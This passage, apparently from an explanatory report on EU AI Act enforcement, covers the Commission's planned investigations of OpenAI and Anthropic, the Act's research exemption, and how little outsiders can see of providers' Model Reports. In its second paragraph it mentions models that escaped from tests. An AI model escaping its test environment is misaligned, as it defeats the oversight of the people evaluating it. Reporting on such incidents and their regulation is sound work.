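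By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened them. They could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act's exemption for research may be an obstacle, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks in internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. The code covers development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to implement.

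These cases concern models that escaped from tests, so they provide little evidence about whether providers reassess their products after ordinary updates. Providers send the full Model Reports only to the AI Office, and they must publish summaries only if these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a provider submitted a six-month update on time, or whether it wrongly called a change immaterial.
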